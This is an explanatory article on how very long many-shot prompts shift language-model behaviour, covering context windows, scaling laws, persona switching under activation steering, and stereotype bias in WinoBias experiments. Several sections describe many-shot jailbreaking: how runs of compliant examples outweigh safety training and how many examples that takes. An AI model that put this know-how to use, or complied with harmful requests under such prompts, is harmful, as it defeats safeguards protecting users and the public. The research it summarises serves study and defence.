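# How very long many-shot prompts can amplify bias and override safety training

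## Long prompts, in-context examples and safety training

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Users steer it with a prompt, the text it receives before it starts to write. A prompt can be just a request, or it can also include worked examples, which are questions with their answers, placed before the question the user wants answered. The model picks up the pattern in the examples and continues it, although the model itself does not change. Researchers call this in-context learning. Each worked example is a "shot", so a zero-shot prompt has none, a few-shot prompt has a handful, and a many-shot prompt has dozens to thousands.

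Many-shot prompts can make a model's answers less fair and override its training to refuse harmful requests. If the examples contain a stereotype or a history of unequal outcomes, the model may continue the pattern. This can happen by accident, for instance when a company pastes its own past decisions into a prompt. Examples can also show an assistant complying with harmful requests, and enough of them can outweigh the model's safety training, a technique known as many-shot jailbreaking. People usually do this deliberately, since someone has to assemble a long series of examples that would have few other uses.

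### Tokens and context windows

Models process text in tokens, which can be single characters, whole words or fragments of long words. According to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, a token in the company's Gemini models is about four characters, and 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 English words.

The context window is the amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can take in at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a "working memory", separate from the much larger body of text used in training. It holds everything in a request, including the developer's standing instructions, any documents and the earlier turns of the conversation, as well as the reply the model is writing. Because earlier exchanges in a long chat stay in the window, they can act as examples even if nobody meant them to.

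Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, had a context window of 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the longest windows have grown about 30-fold a year since mid-2023. By 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted two million tokens. This growth then slowed. In *17 predictions for AI in 2026*, published in the newsletter Understanding AI, Kai Williams gave an 80% chance that frontier models' windows would stay around one million tokens, and specifications from late 2026 mostly match his prediction. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists one million tokens for each of its four current models, from Claude Fable 5.2 down to Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* specification lists 1,050,000, of which at most 922,000 can be input. The third-party site AI Toolbox lists 1,048,576 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

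Models' advertised context length overstates their usable length. Meta claims ten million tokens for Llama 4 Scout, but AI Central's *The million token models*, another newsletter piece, cites independent tests in which the model's recall got worse beyond one million. Anthropic warns customers that accuracy and recall decline as the context window fills. But usable length is growing quickly. Epoch AI found that on two long-context benchmarks, the input length at which the best models reached 80% accuracy rose more than 250-fold in nine months.

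These windows can hold thousands of short examples. In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2025) could fit between 100 and 162 labelled examples into Llama 2's original window, depending on the dataset. A version of the same model adapted to 80,000 tokens held 1,750 or more. At that rate, a million-token window would hold over 20,000.

### One request with 0, 5 and 200 examples

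Suppose a bank wants to sort customer messages. Banking-77, a public dataset for testing this kind of sorting, has 77 categories with labels such as "top up failed" and "lost or stolen card". A customer writes that her wallet, with her bank card in it, disappeared on a train.

With no examples, the model has only the message and an instruction to classify it. It may well answer "theft report" or "urgent", which are sensible answers but useless to software that expects one of 77 exact labels. Listing the labels in the instruction would fix the wording but would not show how the bank distinguishes between similar categories.

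Five examples are enough to show that the answer should be a short label and nothing else, but they can include at most five of the 77 labels. If the right label is missing, the model has to make one up in the same style.

With 200 randomly drawn examples, and assuming for simplicity that all 77 labels are equally common, about 71 labels would appear at least once, and the average label would appear two or three times. The model then has most of the bank's label names and some evidence about borderline cases, so it is much more likely to return "lost or stolen card".

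*Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) sets this out formally. Given *k* example pairs of inputs and outputs and a new input *x′*, the model produces

*y* = LM(*x′* | (*x*₁, *y*₁), …, (*x*ₖ, *y*ₖ)).

The model's weights, the numbers set during training, are the same whether *k* is 0, 5 or 200, so removing the examples restores the earlier behaviour. The expression does not distinguish regularities the user meant to teach from those they did not. If the bank's staff had tended to file messages in broken English under "suspected fraud", that tendency would be part of the pattern too.

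### Why people use hundreds of examples

The older way to adapt a model to a task is fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights by training it further on the examples. Fine-tuning takes computing power and leaves the developer with a separate model to run for each task, whereas a long prompt needs only the examples.

Adding many examples to a prompt can also improve accuracy substantially. Bertsch and colleagues tested models of about seven billion parameters, small by current standards, on five classification datasets. They drew examples at random and averaged results over ten shuffles. They also restricted the output to valid labels, so that the scores would not merely reflect the models learning the answer format. For the version of Llama 2 with an 80,000-token context window, going from 10 examples to 1,000 raised accuracy by 36.8 percentage points on average. The table gives the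 best accuracy for each window and the number of examples at which the longer-window model reached 95% of its best accuracy.

| Dataset | Number of labels | Best accuracy, 4,096-token window | Best accuracy, 80,000-token window | Examples needed for 95% of best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 6 | 82.3% | 90.0% | 75 |
| TREC-fine | 50 | 61.4% | 77.2% | 500 |
| NLU | 68 | 76.9% | 87.5% | 500 |
| Banking-77 | 77 | 56.4% | 88.1% | 750 |
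| Clinic-150 | 151 | 60.9% | 89.3% | 1,000 |

The two accuracy columns come from different versions of Llama 2, but both versions performed about equally well on short prompts, so most of the difference probably comes from the added examples. Tasks with many labels gained the most, as the bank example would suggest.

Larger models have less to gain on tasks like these. When Bertsch and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B between 50 and 3,000 examples from Clinic-150, accuracy levelled off early, and part of the improvement came from the models producing fewer invalid labels. Across the 18 translation, summarization, reasoning and classification datasets in *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models*, performance generally rose with the number of examples, levelled off, and began to fall as the prompt neared the limit of the context window.

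Prompting had mixed results compared with fine-tuning. With a relatively small set of examples, it generally beat LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of added weights. But full fine-tuning on far more examples than the context window could hold gave the best accuracy on most of the datasets. A fine-tuned model also needs less compute to run, because it doesn't have to attend to a thousand examples for each answer. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that a developer who cares mostly about running costs might do better to fine-tune on 4,096 examples than to prompt with 1,000.

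Many-shot prompting also reduces the work of choosing examples, which matters for bias. On Banking-77, picking the examples most similar to each new message beat random choice by 51.5 points with one example in the prompt, but by only 4.9 points with 1,500. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* reports a similar pattern for newer models. It compares four selection methods with random choice across 54 combinations of model and dataset, and the best of the four was significantly better in only seven. Where there were too few real examples, filling the context window with model-written ones improved results by about 5%.

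A developer who follows this evidence will fill the prompt with whatever records are available. Someone who picks five examples reads them all, but hardly anyone reads 2,000 rows exported from a database. These experiments scored how well the models did the task, so they could not show what else the models had learned from the rows. The models coped with noisy examples on the simpler tasks, but that is little reassurance about biased ones, because random errors tend to cancel out while a consistent slant against one group adds up.

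### Pre-training and safety training

Developers train a model in stages, the first and largest of which is pre-training. The model predicts each next token in a vast collection of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Much of that text, such as price lists, transcripts, tables and exam papers with answer keys, is repetitive in form. A model can predict such text well only by using the earlier part of a document as evidence about the later part. For example, if the first nine questions have one-word answers, the tenth probably does too. In-context learning grows out of this use of earlier text, though researchers still disagree about the exact mechanism.

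After pre-training alone, a model has no consistent tendency to refuse requests. Given the beginning of a harmful document, it tends to continue it. For safety training, developers first fine-tune the model on sample conversations in which an assistant behaves well. They then use reinforcement learning, in which people or automated graders score the model's replies and training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. After safety training, a refusal is by far the most likely response to a plainly harmful request.

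Both stages of training finish before the user types anything, and the model's output depends on both its weights and the prompt. Safety training makes refusal very probable for the sorts of prompts it covered, but it leaves in place the mechanism by which earlier text changes the probability of later text. A run of examples acts through this mechanism, and its effect tends to follow a power law in the number of examples. Developers cannot simply remove the mechanism, because it also lets a model follow an instruction from three pages back or sort a bank's messages.

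Developers have reasons to want models to learn more from their prompts. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* argues that very long prompts could let models keep acquiring knowledge after their release, which current systems do badly. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers that GPT-6 Astra follows long instructions better than its predecessors but "can also be more sensitive to information in context". This warning concerns stray instructions in files, which can make the model stop work early, so it isn't evidence about worked examples. It does suggest that newer models still depend on what the prompt contains.

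In-context learning needs far less computing power than fine-tuning, which helps ordinary users. Bertsch and colleagues point out that this also makes the method easier to misuse, and they cite a 2024 finding by Cem Anil and colleagues that many-shot prompts could jailbreak some models.

### Two kinds of bias, and what counts as amplification

"Bias" covers two problems here. One is stereotyped representation, in which the model's answers link a group with a trait or role without support from the text. In a typical test, researchers describe a nurse and a surgeon without indicating either one's sex, then ask the model which of them is the woman. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and researchers can count how often the model picks the nurse instead.

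The other kind of bias is unequal treatment, which arises when a model makes or supports decisions about people. Researchers compare groups either by outcome (the share of each group that gets a loan) or by error (the share of creditworthy applicants in each group whom the model wrongly turns down). These measures can give different results when the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of creditworthy people. If 80% of one group and 60% of the other can repay, a model that makes no mistakes has an error rate of zero for both groups, but its approval rates differ by 20 percentage points. A model can also do well on one kind of bias and badly on the other, for example by treating loan applicants evenly while writing stories in which every engineer is a man.

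Let *D*(*k*) be the measured disparity, or the rate of stereotyped answers, when the prompt contains *k* examples. The examples amplify bias if *D*(*k*) is larger than *D*(0), the value for the same test questions in a zero-shot prompt, and reduce it if *D*(*k*) is smaller. A model that is badly biased with no examples and equally biased with 200 shows no amplification.

Adding examples to a prompt can improve a model's accuracy for every group and still widen the gap between groups. For example, a hypothetical model might classify 70% of cases correctly for one group and 66% for another without examples, and 92% and 80% with 200 examples. The gap would triple, from 4 points to 12.

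The comparison also has weaknesses. If *D* measures only the size of a gap, it stays the same when a model favours one group by six points without examples and the other group by six points with them, even though the examples have reversed which group is disadvantaged. The zero-shot figure can also be unreliable, because a model without examples gives more answers in the wrong format. A researcher has to either discard those answers or count them as errors, and if they are more common for one group, that choice alone can change *D*(0).

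## How repeated examples shift a model's predictions

The effect of a long prompt, whether it carries a stereotype or a series of harmful answers, depends on how much each added example changes the probability of the model's next answer. Researchers model this effect with either a power law or a Bayesian law. The power law describes how the probability changes as examples are added but does little to explain why. The Bayesian law treats the examples as evidence about which of several familiar tasks the model should be doing. The two fit real models about equally well, but they give different estimates of how many more examples it takes to bring out a behaviour once training has made it rarer.

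### A power law in the number of examples

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues measured how likely models were to give particular harmful answers after *n* examples of similar answers. They used the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to an answer, so lower values mean likelier answers. An answer with a 50% chance has a value of 0.69, one with a 1% chance 4.6, and one with a one-in-a-million chance 13.8. This measure can detect changes that counting how often a model complies would miss, since the count can stay at zero while the probability of compliance rises a thousandfold.

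On every task they tried, the average followed the same formula:

E[−log P(answer | *n* examples)] = *C n*^(−α) + *K*.

E stands for the average over test questions and random choices of examples, and P for the probability of the answer given the prompt. *C* is loosely called the intercept, but it describes the curve's level after one example, because the formula has no finite value at *n* = 0. The exponent α sets how fast the curve falls as examples are added. *K* is the level the curve approaches as the number of examples grows without limit, so a large *K* means that even endless examples would leave the answer improbable. If *K* is zero, the curve is a straight line with slope −α when both axes are logarithmic.

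Suppose, for illustration, that *C* = 4, α = 0.5 and *K* = 0. After one example the negative log-likelihood is 4, a probability of about 2%. After four examples it is 2 (14%), after 16 it is 1 (37%), and after 64 it is 0.5 (61%). Each halving requires four times as many examples. If training doubles *C* to 8, reaching a negative log-likelihood of 1 takes 64 examples instead of 16. In general, reaching a level *L* takes (*C*/*L*)^(1/α) examples, so doubling *C* multiplies the number by 2^(1/α), which is 4 if α is 0.5, 16 if it is 0.25, and 1,024 if it is 0.1.

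The formula predicts the probability of one exact answer. For a yes-or-no question, giving that answer is the behaviour being measured. For a harmful request with a long reply, the negative log-probabilities in the experiments reached several hundred, because any exact sequence of words is very improbable. A model can also comply in different words, so the curve shows that compliance is becoming more likely, but not how often the model complies.

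Anil and colleagues also found power laws on harmless tasks. They tested the underlying model of Claude 2.0, before its safety training, on six question-answering datasets covering logic, trivia, common sense and similar subjects. They took the result as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking works through the same mechanism as ordinary in-context learning, but the evidence is fairly weak because quite different processes can produce power laws.

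Power laws also appear outside language. *Video models are in-context learners* (2026) fits one to the errors of video models. In one of its plots, the error falls by 5.9% each time the number of examples doubles, which implies an exponent of about 0.09. At that rate, halving the error would take about 2,700 times as many examples.

It is less clear how the exponent depends on model size. Within the Claude 2.0 family, Anil and colleagues found that larger models had larger exponents and so needed fewer examples. But for an older family of models, on two harmless datasets, they could fit all sizes accurately with the same exponent, varying only the floor *K*.

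### Examples as evidence about the task

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) assume in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* that a model learns many tasks during pre-training and uses the examples in a prompt to infer which one applies. Each task starts with a weight, called its prior, and Bayes' theorem gives the weights after *n* examples.

With two tasks the derivation is short. Call the behaviour in the examples "+" and the model's usual behaviour "−", with priors ρ₊ and ρ₋. Suppose each example has probability *P*₊ if the task is "+" and *P*₋ if it is "−". If the examples are independent once the task is fixed, the probability of seeing all *n* is (*P*₊)^*n* under the first task and (*P*₋)^*n* under the second. By Bayes' theorem, the new weight of each task is proportional to its prior times this probability. Dividing one weight by the other cancels the constant of proportionality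 and leaves the odds:

odds after *n* examples = (ρ₊/ρ₋) × (*P*₊/*P*₋)^*n*.

Real examples are several tokens long, and some are more informative than others. Arora and colleagues therefore multiply *n* by a fitted number, which gives

odds after *n* examples = (ρ₊/ρ₋) × (*P*₊/*P*₋)^(*Kn*).

This *K* is the efficiency of in-context learning and is unrelated to the *K* in the power law, which is the lower limit of a curve. An efficiency of 0.5 means the model needs two examples to learn what the ideal calculation would get from one.

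The probability of the next answer is an average of *P*₊ and *P*₋, weighted by how probable each task is after the examples. It therefore rises towards *P*₊ but cannot exceed it. Even if the model assigns all the probability to the task of imitating the examples, its ability at that task still limits how well it imitates them. The derivation makes a large simplification by treating all the examples in a prompt as identical.

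Suppose the prior odds of some unwanted behaviour are one in a million, each example is 1.2 times as probable under that behaviour as under the model's usual one, and *K* is 1. The odds become even when 1.2^*n* reaches a million, which takes about 76 examples. If training cuts the prior odds to one in a billion, it takes about 114. The table gives the probability of the unwanted behaviour in this invented case.

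| Examples | Prior odds of one in a million | Prior odds of one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.0000001% |
| 50 | 0.9% | 0.0009% |
| 76 | 51% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 99% | 8% |
| 114 | 99.9% | 52% |
| 150 | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

Making the behaviour a thousand times rarer has raised the number of examples needed to produce it by only 38. Another thousandfold cut would add another 38, because each example multiplies the odds by the same factor. A developer who tests the model without examples would see an enormous improvement from either cut, but someone using a long prompt full of examples would hardly notice.

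Safety training gives more protection under the power law than under the Bayesian law. Suppose training reduces the starting probability from one in a million to one in a trillion, which doubles the starting negative log-likelihood from 13.8 to 27.6. In the Bayesian example, the number of examples needed also doubles, from 76 to 152. If *C* doubles along with the starting value, the power law with *K* = 0 multiplies the number by four when α is 0.5 and by 16 when it is 0.25. The training doesn't set an upper limit on what examples can do under either law. Setting a limit would require a higher floor or an exponent near zero in the power law, or, in the Bayesian law, a model that could no longer perform the task or learn from the examples. Arora and colleagues' fits suggest that safety training mostly lowers the prior.

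### How well the laws fit

Arora and colleagues compared their law with the power law and two other curves. One was the bounded power law, a variant from Anil and colleagues that levels off for both very few and very many examples. The other was a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, plotted against the logarithm of the number of examples.

They first generated artificial text so that they would know the right answer. The text came from five hidden Markov models, simple random processes that each produce their own patterns of symbols. They then trained small models with the GPT-2 design on an equal mixture of the five. Each test prompt contained a series of sequences from one process. They fitted each curve to all the data, and then separately to the first 5% of the points to see how well it predicted the other 95%. They measured error as the typical miss divided by the average true probability,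 so 0.05 means a miss of about 5% of the average.

| Law | Formula | Error, all synthetic data | Error, predicting from the first 5% | Average error, real models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | *Cn*^(−α) + *K* | 0.0274 | 0.0621 | 0.1675 |
| Bounded power | *C*(1 + *n*/*n*_c)^(−α) + *K* | 0.0272 | 0.1138 | 0.1637 |
| Logistic | *C*/(1 + (*n*/*n*_c)^(−α)) + *K* | 0.0268 | 0.0814 | 0.1599 |
| Bayesian | reweighting of tasks | 0.0279 | 0.0493 | 0.1628 |

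The logistic law fitted the full synthetic data best and the Bayesian law worst, although the differences were tiny. The Bayesian law was clearly better at extrapolating, with an error of 0.049 against 0.062 for the power law. A safety tester would also want a law that extrapolates well, since a few short prompts could then be used to predict what happens in long ones.

This advantage depends on a modelling choice. With five tasks, the full Bayesian law has 31 adjustable numbers, which Arora and colleagues cut to 16 by assuming that some of the probabilities are equal. The full version extrapolated worst, with an error of 0.182. Another way of setting probabilities equal gave an error of 0.060, barely better than the power law. So the success comes partly from Bayes' theorem and partly from a simplification that was either lucky or well judged.

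The law's fitted values also made sense, which is a better reason to take the law seriously. The fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal, as expected given that the five processes were equally common in training. The fitted efficiency *K* mostly rose when each example was longer and so carried more information.

The tests on real models used seven instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, with one billion to 405 billion parameters. They covered two reasoning benchmarks, three sets of personality questions and a set of harmful requests. All four laws were off by around 16%, much more than on the synthetic data. Most of the differences between them were not statistically significant, but the logistic curve, which is not based on any theory of learning, did significantly better than the Bayesian law. Arora and colleagues therefore say only that a Bayesian reading is compatible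 with how language models behave.

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) tested the updating more directly in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* by giving models sequences of flips from a biased coin, for which the correct update can be calculated. The models often started with skewed expectations about coins but then updated broadly as Bayes' theorem requires, and most of their errors came from the bad starting point. Flips in the prompt also affected predictions more than an explicit statement of the coin's bias did. The task is very simple, but it separates the prior from the evidence, which a fitted curve can do only indirectly.

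Adding examples can eventually lower a model's accuracy, although all four curves also assume that more examples keep pushing the model the same way with diminishing effect. According to *MachineLearningLM* (2025), the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini on a set of harmless tasks rose by only about 1.8% between 8 and 512 examples, and it fell between 64 and 512. A model trained specifically to learn from many examples gained over 15%. Prompt length itself may be part of the cause, since adding even meaningless text can make a model fail. Arora and colleagues saw many models get worse near the end of the context window and left the last tenth of it out of their fits.

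### Sudden changes of persona

In the worked example, the probability of the unwanted task barely seems to change over the first 50 examples, then rises from 1% to 99% over about the next 50. Every example raises the logarithm of the odds by the same amount, including those around the turning point. The early rise is invisible in the model's answers because the task is still very rare when its odds go from one in a million to one in a thousand. A later rise from one in ten to ten to one changes the answers dramatically.

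*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) used this idea to predict when a model will switch persona. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it would make a given statement, and included in the prompt up to 128 earlier answers that fit a persona such as a psychopath, a narcissist or a moral nihilist. The answer that fit the persona was yes for half of the questions and no for the other half, so the model could not succeed just by repeating one word.

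The researchers also changed the model's internal state directly, using activation steering. As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. They recorded the average activations for answers that fit a persona and for answers that do not, and took the difference. Adding a multiple of this difference to the activations at one layer pushes the model towards the persona, and subtracting it pushes the model away.

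In their account, steering changes the prior and the examples supply evidence, so the two should add up:

log odds of the persona = *am* + *b* + γ*N*^(1−α).

*N* is the number of examples and *m* the strength of the steering. The constant *b* is the logarithm of the prior odds without steering, and *a* and γ convert steering and examples into evidence. Without steering, and with α = 0, the formula is the Bayesian law for two tasks. With α between 0 and 1, later examples count for less than earlier ones. If the information in the *n*th example shrinks as *n*^(−α), the total from *N* examples grows as *N*^(1−α), which gives the power law. Bigelow and colleagues took this step from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), which derives it for the updates a model receives during training.

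The persona takes over when the log odds reach zero, which happens at

*N** = [−(*am* + *b*)/γ]^(1/(1−α)).

A low prior is more protective when each additional example adds less evidence. With α = 0.5, doubling the size of *b* quadruples the number of examples needed, rather than doubling it as under the plain Bayesian law.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula with 29 steering strengths and 25 prompt lengths, averaging over 100 random prompts for each combination. They repeatedly set aside the results for about three neighbouring strengths, fitted the formula to the rest, and predicted the missing ones. Across the five personas, the correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.98 for probabilities and 0.97 for crossover points. The formula did about as well on Llama 3.1 70B, which adopted a persona after only a few examples. The crossover correlation was 0.97 for Gemma 2 9B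 and 0.91 for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. The approach also worked on a task without personas, a sentiment test with swapped labels in the examples (0.96), and somewhat less well on traits the models already tended to show (0.87).

The test behind these impressive figures was easier than it may sound. Most of the held-out cases used steering strengths between those the formula had already been fitted to, and the fitting data covered the full range of prompt lengths at each strength, so the test didn't require predicting a switch at 80 examples from the first ten. The formula also describes averages over many prompts, so it can't be used to predict when one particular conversation will switch. Anil's and Arora's groups used personality questions from the same collection, so the three sets of results are less independent than they look.

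The study adds an intervention to the earlier curve-fitting. Steering moved the learning curve left or right but kept its shape roughly the same, as expected if the prior and the evidence are separate quantities. However, very strong steering pushed the answers towards 50/50, even with long prompts, and steering had no clear effect on some models, including Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. The derivation also assumes that the directions for different concepts barely overlap. *Stories in Space* (2026) finds that they do overlap for related emotions in Llama 3.1 8B, where steering towards sadness, for example, also made the model detect more anger.

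### What happens inside the model

A formula can predict a model's answers without resembling the calculation behind them. Several studies have therefore looked at the activations, with mixed results.

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, found a pattern in models' activations that resembles a changing belief. A task vector is a direction in the activations that stands for one task. In small models they trained on artificial data, the activations were close to a weighted average of the task vectors, and the weights closely followed the correct Bayesian ones. When the researchers changed the weights, the predictions changed to match. When they gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 statements by one of three personas, the weight on the right persona rose from one third to 0.95. They describe the Llama result as qualitative because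 nobody knows the correct weights for a real language model.

The same experiments suggest that the Bayesian law is incomplete, because it can only reweight tasks from a fixed list. When the training data were varied enough, the small models could also learn tasks they had never seen, and they used a separate part of the activations to do it. In one experiment, removing the task-vector part erased everything the models had learned from the prompt about familiar tasks but only 13% of what they had learned about new ones. Removing the other part erased only 2% of what they had learned about familiar tasks but nearly 100% for new ones. A model has presumably encountered widespread stereotypes in pre-training, but it may not have encountered one bank's unusual way of filing customer messages, which it would then have to learn through this second mechanism.

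In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose instead that harmful examples act like a temporary round of fine-tuning. They tracked the activations for one fixed harmful request in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B as the number of examples rose from 1 to 16. With each increase, the activations moved further from the region typical of harmful requests and closer to the region typical of harmless ones. The researchers also argue mathematically that processing the examples has nearly the same effect as a small training step on them.

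Their observation fits this theory, but it fits the Bayesian one too, since a steady shift of weight from one task to another would also move the activations along a path. The theory is supposed to explain why the effect grows with more examples, but its formula averages the training steps over the examples instead of adding them up. With similar examples, the predicted shift would therefore be about as large for 16 as for one unless the step size also grew.

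Other researchers have looked for the parts of the network responsible, and one candidate is the induction head. An attention head is a component that gathers information from earlier tokens. An induction head is an attention head that finds earlier occurrences of the current token and copies what came next. If a text has mentioned "Ms Okafor" once, an induction head makes "Okafor" more likely after the next "Ms". Such a component could also continue a series of similar answers.

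Anil and colleagues showed that a simplified model of this kind produces a power law. In their model, each example leaves a summary at its last token, and one attention head averages the summaries and passes the result on. The average of *n* random examples differs from the true average by an amount that shrinks as 1/√*n*. Errors in opposite directions largely cancel in their effect on the answer, and the remaining effect shrinks as 1/*n*. The probability of a harmful answer therefore approaches its limit as a power law with an exponent of 1. Copying by induction heads is a special case of this model.

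Anil and colleagues left it to others to check whether real models work this way. Arora and colleagues think they do not, because the simplified model predicts curves that level off only at large numbers of examples, while curves that level off at both small and large numbers fit real models better.

Experiments that switch off attention heads have also weakened the case that induction heads drive few-shot learning. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared them with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task the examples demonstrate. The two groups hardly overlapped, and few-shot learning depended mainly on the function-vector heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same for three more models on 19 tasks. On ordinary web text, though, the damage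 from switching off induction heads kept growing as the model got further into the text, while the damage from switching off function-vector heads soon levelled off. Induction heads might therefore matter more in very long prompts than the few-shot results suggest, but these experiments did not include prompts with hundreds of examples.

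## Stereotypes carried by examples and by conversation history

Common stereotypes appear many times in pre-training data, so stereotyped examples in a prompt mostly repeat a pattern the model would have followed anyway. In an experiment with up to 100 such examples, a measure of gender bias rose by less than three percentage points. Examples that contradicted the stereotype lowered the measure by a larger amount. Stereotyped remarks from earlier in a conversation, or from a stored record of past conversations, sometimes had larger effects, but these varied widely between models.

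### How a correct example can carry a stereotype

In the sentence "The carpenter met the librarian after she had finished work," "she" could refer to either person, so a model that picks the librarian is relying on an association between librarians and women.

Suppose the prompt also contains worked examples, such as "The secretary phoned the mechanic and asked him for an invoice. Who is 'him'? The mechanic." Grammar alone makes this answer correct, since a secretary asking himself would need "himself". But the example also pairs a man with a job that mostly men do. If every example in the prompt does the same, two rules fit all of them: follow the grammar, or match the pronoun to the sex people associate with the job. The rules lead to different answers when a sentence breaks the stereotype. When a sentence is ambiguous, grammar doesn't determine the answer, and the model can use the stereotype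 instead.

Models do pick up incidental pairings like this. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) gave Llama 3 8B and the older GPT-Neo 2.7B between 2 and 32 examples in which one label went with long texts and the other with short ones. The models generally began to use length as a clue at around eight examples, and the effect usually grew with more. *BiasICL* (2025) tested for a similar effect with medical images by varying how often each group's examples carried a positive label.

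Before it reads the prompt, a model probably already associates librarians with women but is unlikely to associate text length with a label. The length experiments may therefore be a poor guide to how much stereotyped examples add to its bias.

### Up to 100 examples about occupations

*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) measured this directly using WinoBias, a benchmark of 3,160 sentences. Each sentence contains a pronoun and two occupations, one held mostly by men and the other mostly by women, according to US labour statistics. Half the sentences have male pronouns and half have female ones. Grammar determines who the pronoun refers to in half of all the sentences, but not in the rest. Llama 3 8B answered multiple-choice questions about the pronoun.

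For each of the 40 occupations, the researchers measured how often the model chose it when the pronoun was male and subtracted how often it did so when the pronoun was female. If a model picks the carpenter in 80% of the sentences with "he" and 30% of those with "she", carpenters score +50 points. An occupation scores zero if the model picks it equally often with either pronoun, and below zero if the model picks it more often with female pronouns. The aggregate selection bias is the average of these scores, ignoring their signs so that opposite biases do not cancel out.

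There were three kinds of example sets. Stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sets both used sentences with clear grammar, but the answers matched the stereotype in the first and went against it in the second. Neutral sets mixed these two kinds of sentences with ambiguous ones whose correct answer was "Unknown", in roughly equal parts. The table gives the aggregate selection bias for each kind of set.

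| Examples in the prompt | Stereotypical | Anti-stereotypical | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.8% | 27.8% | 27.8% |
| 20 | 27.1% | 24.3% | 26.3% |
| 40 | 30.8% | 25.4% | 20.6% |
| 60 | 30.2% | 22.2% | 21.2% |
| 80 | 28.8% | 19.3% | 22.1% |
| 100 | 30.6% | 20.6% | 18.3% |

The stereotypical examples amplified bias by only 2.9 points, and the score stopped rising at 40 examples. Even this increase is uncertain. When Sivakumar and colleagues opened the prompt with an irrelevant statement, such as that all people are alive, the score averaged 28.9%, so a change of a point or so can come from wording alone. The zero-shot figure is also doubtful, because the paper prints the same eight zero-shot results for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, which looks like a copying error, and elsewhere gives Llama's starting point as 26.95%.

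The increase also disappeared when the examples used occupations not in WinoBias. With 100 such stereotypical examples, the score was 26.5%, and it was below the zero-shot score at all five prompt lengths. Llama may therefore have learned something about particular jobs, but there is little sign that it learned to stereotype in general.

The Bayesian account of in-context learning could explain why anti-stereotypical examples had the larger effect. A stereotypical example with clear grammar is about equally probable whether the task is to follow the grammar or the stereotype, so even a hundred such examples are weak evidence for either. An anti-stereotypical example is improbable if the task is to follow the stereotype, so it is evidence against that task. Sivakumar and colleagues did not test this explanation.

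A lower bias score does not always mean better judgement. With 100 neutral examples, the model's accuracy on the grammatically clear sentences fell from 94.9% to 83.1%. About a third of those examples had "Unknown" as the answer, and a model that answers "Unknown" more often will score as less biased whatever it has learned about gender. Accuracy also fell to 90.5% with anti-stereotypical examples, but rose to 96.9% with stereotypical ones.

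The lowest score, 15.1%, came from a prompt with 100 anti-stereotypical examples that more often used the occupations on which the model was most biased. On the clear sentences, this prompt often reversed the bias, including for carpenters. The score ignores the direction of bias, so part of the 15.1% is this reversed bias.

One hundred short examples fill only a small part of a current context window, so these results cover the low end of the many-shot range. Llama 3 8B is also a small model from 2024. The larger Llama 3 70B scored only 9.9% without examples.

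### Why the pattern of bias stays the same

Sivakumar and colleagues mainly studied whether the biases a model acquires in training persist when users prompt it for a task, which they call bias transfer. To measure the model's own bias, they removed the multiple-choice question and compared the probabilities the model gave to the two occupations as the next words. Llama 3 8B scored 36.9%. Across the 40 occupations, the correlation between these scores and the scores under each prompt was at least 0.90 for every number and kind of example.

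Bias can shrink a lot while the correlation stays high, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. Suppose a model's bias scores are +60 for carpenters, +20 for cooks, −20 for cashiers and −60 for librarians, and a prompt halves all four. The average size of the bias falls from 40 to 20, but the correlation between the old and new scores is exactly 1. Similarly, with 100 neutral examples, the bias was about half the model's own (18.3% against 36.9%) and the correlation was 0.91. Balancing the examples in a prompt may therefore greatly improve the overall bias score while the remaining errors still fall on the same groups.

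The pattern held across all four instruction-tuned models that Sivakumar and colleagues tested, with a correlation of at least 0.94 whether the prompt had no examples or three. Three mixed examples slightly reduced the size of the bias in Llama 3 8B and Falcon 40B and slightly increased it in Llama 3 70B and Mistral 7B. Instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests, had also changed little. It reduced Mistral's own bias from 40.9% to 34.1%, and the scores before and after tuning had a correlation of 0.99.

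The match was uneven on questions about groups other than men and women. Correlations were at least 0.98 for age and socio-economic status but as low as 0.42 for nationality. Sivakumar and colleagues make no causal claim from these correlations. But prompting leaves the weights unchanged, so it would be surprising if the two sets of biases had separate origins.

### Small changes in context

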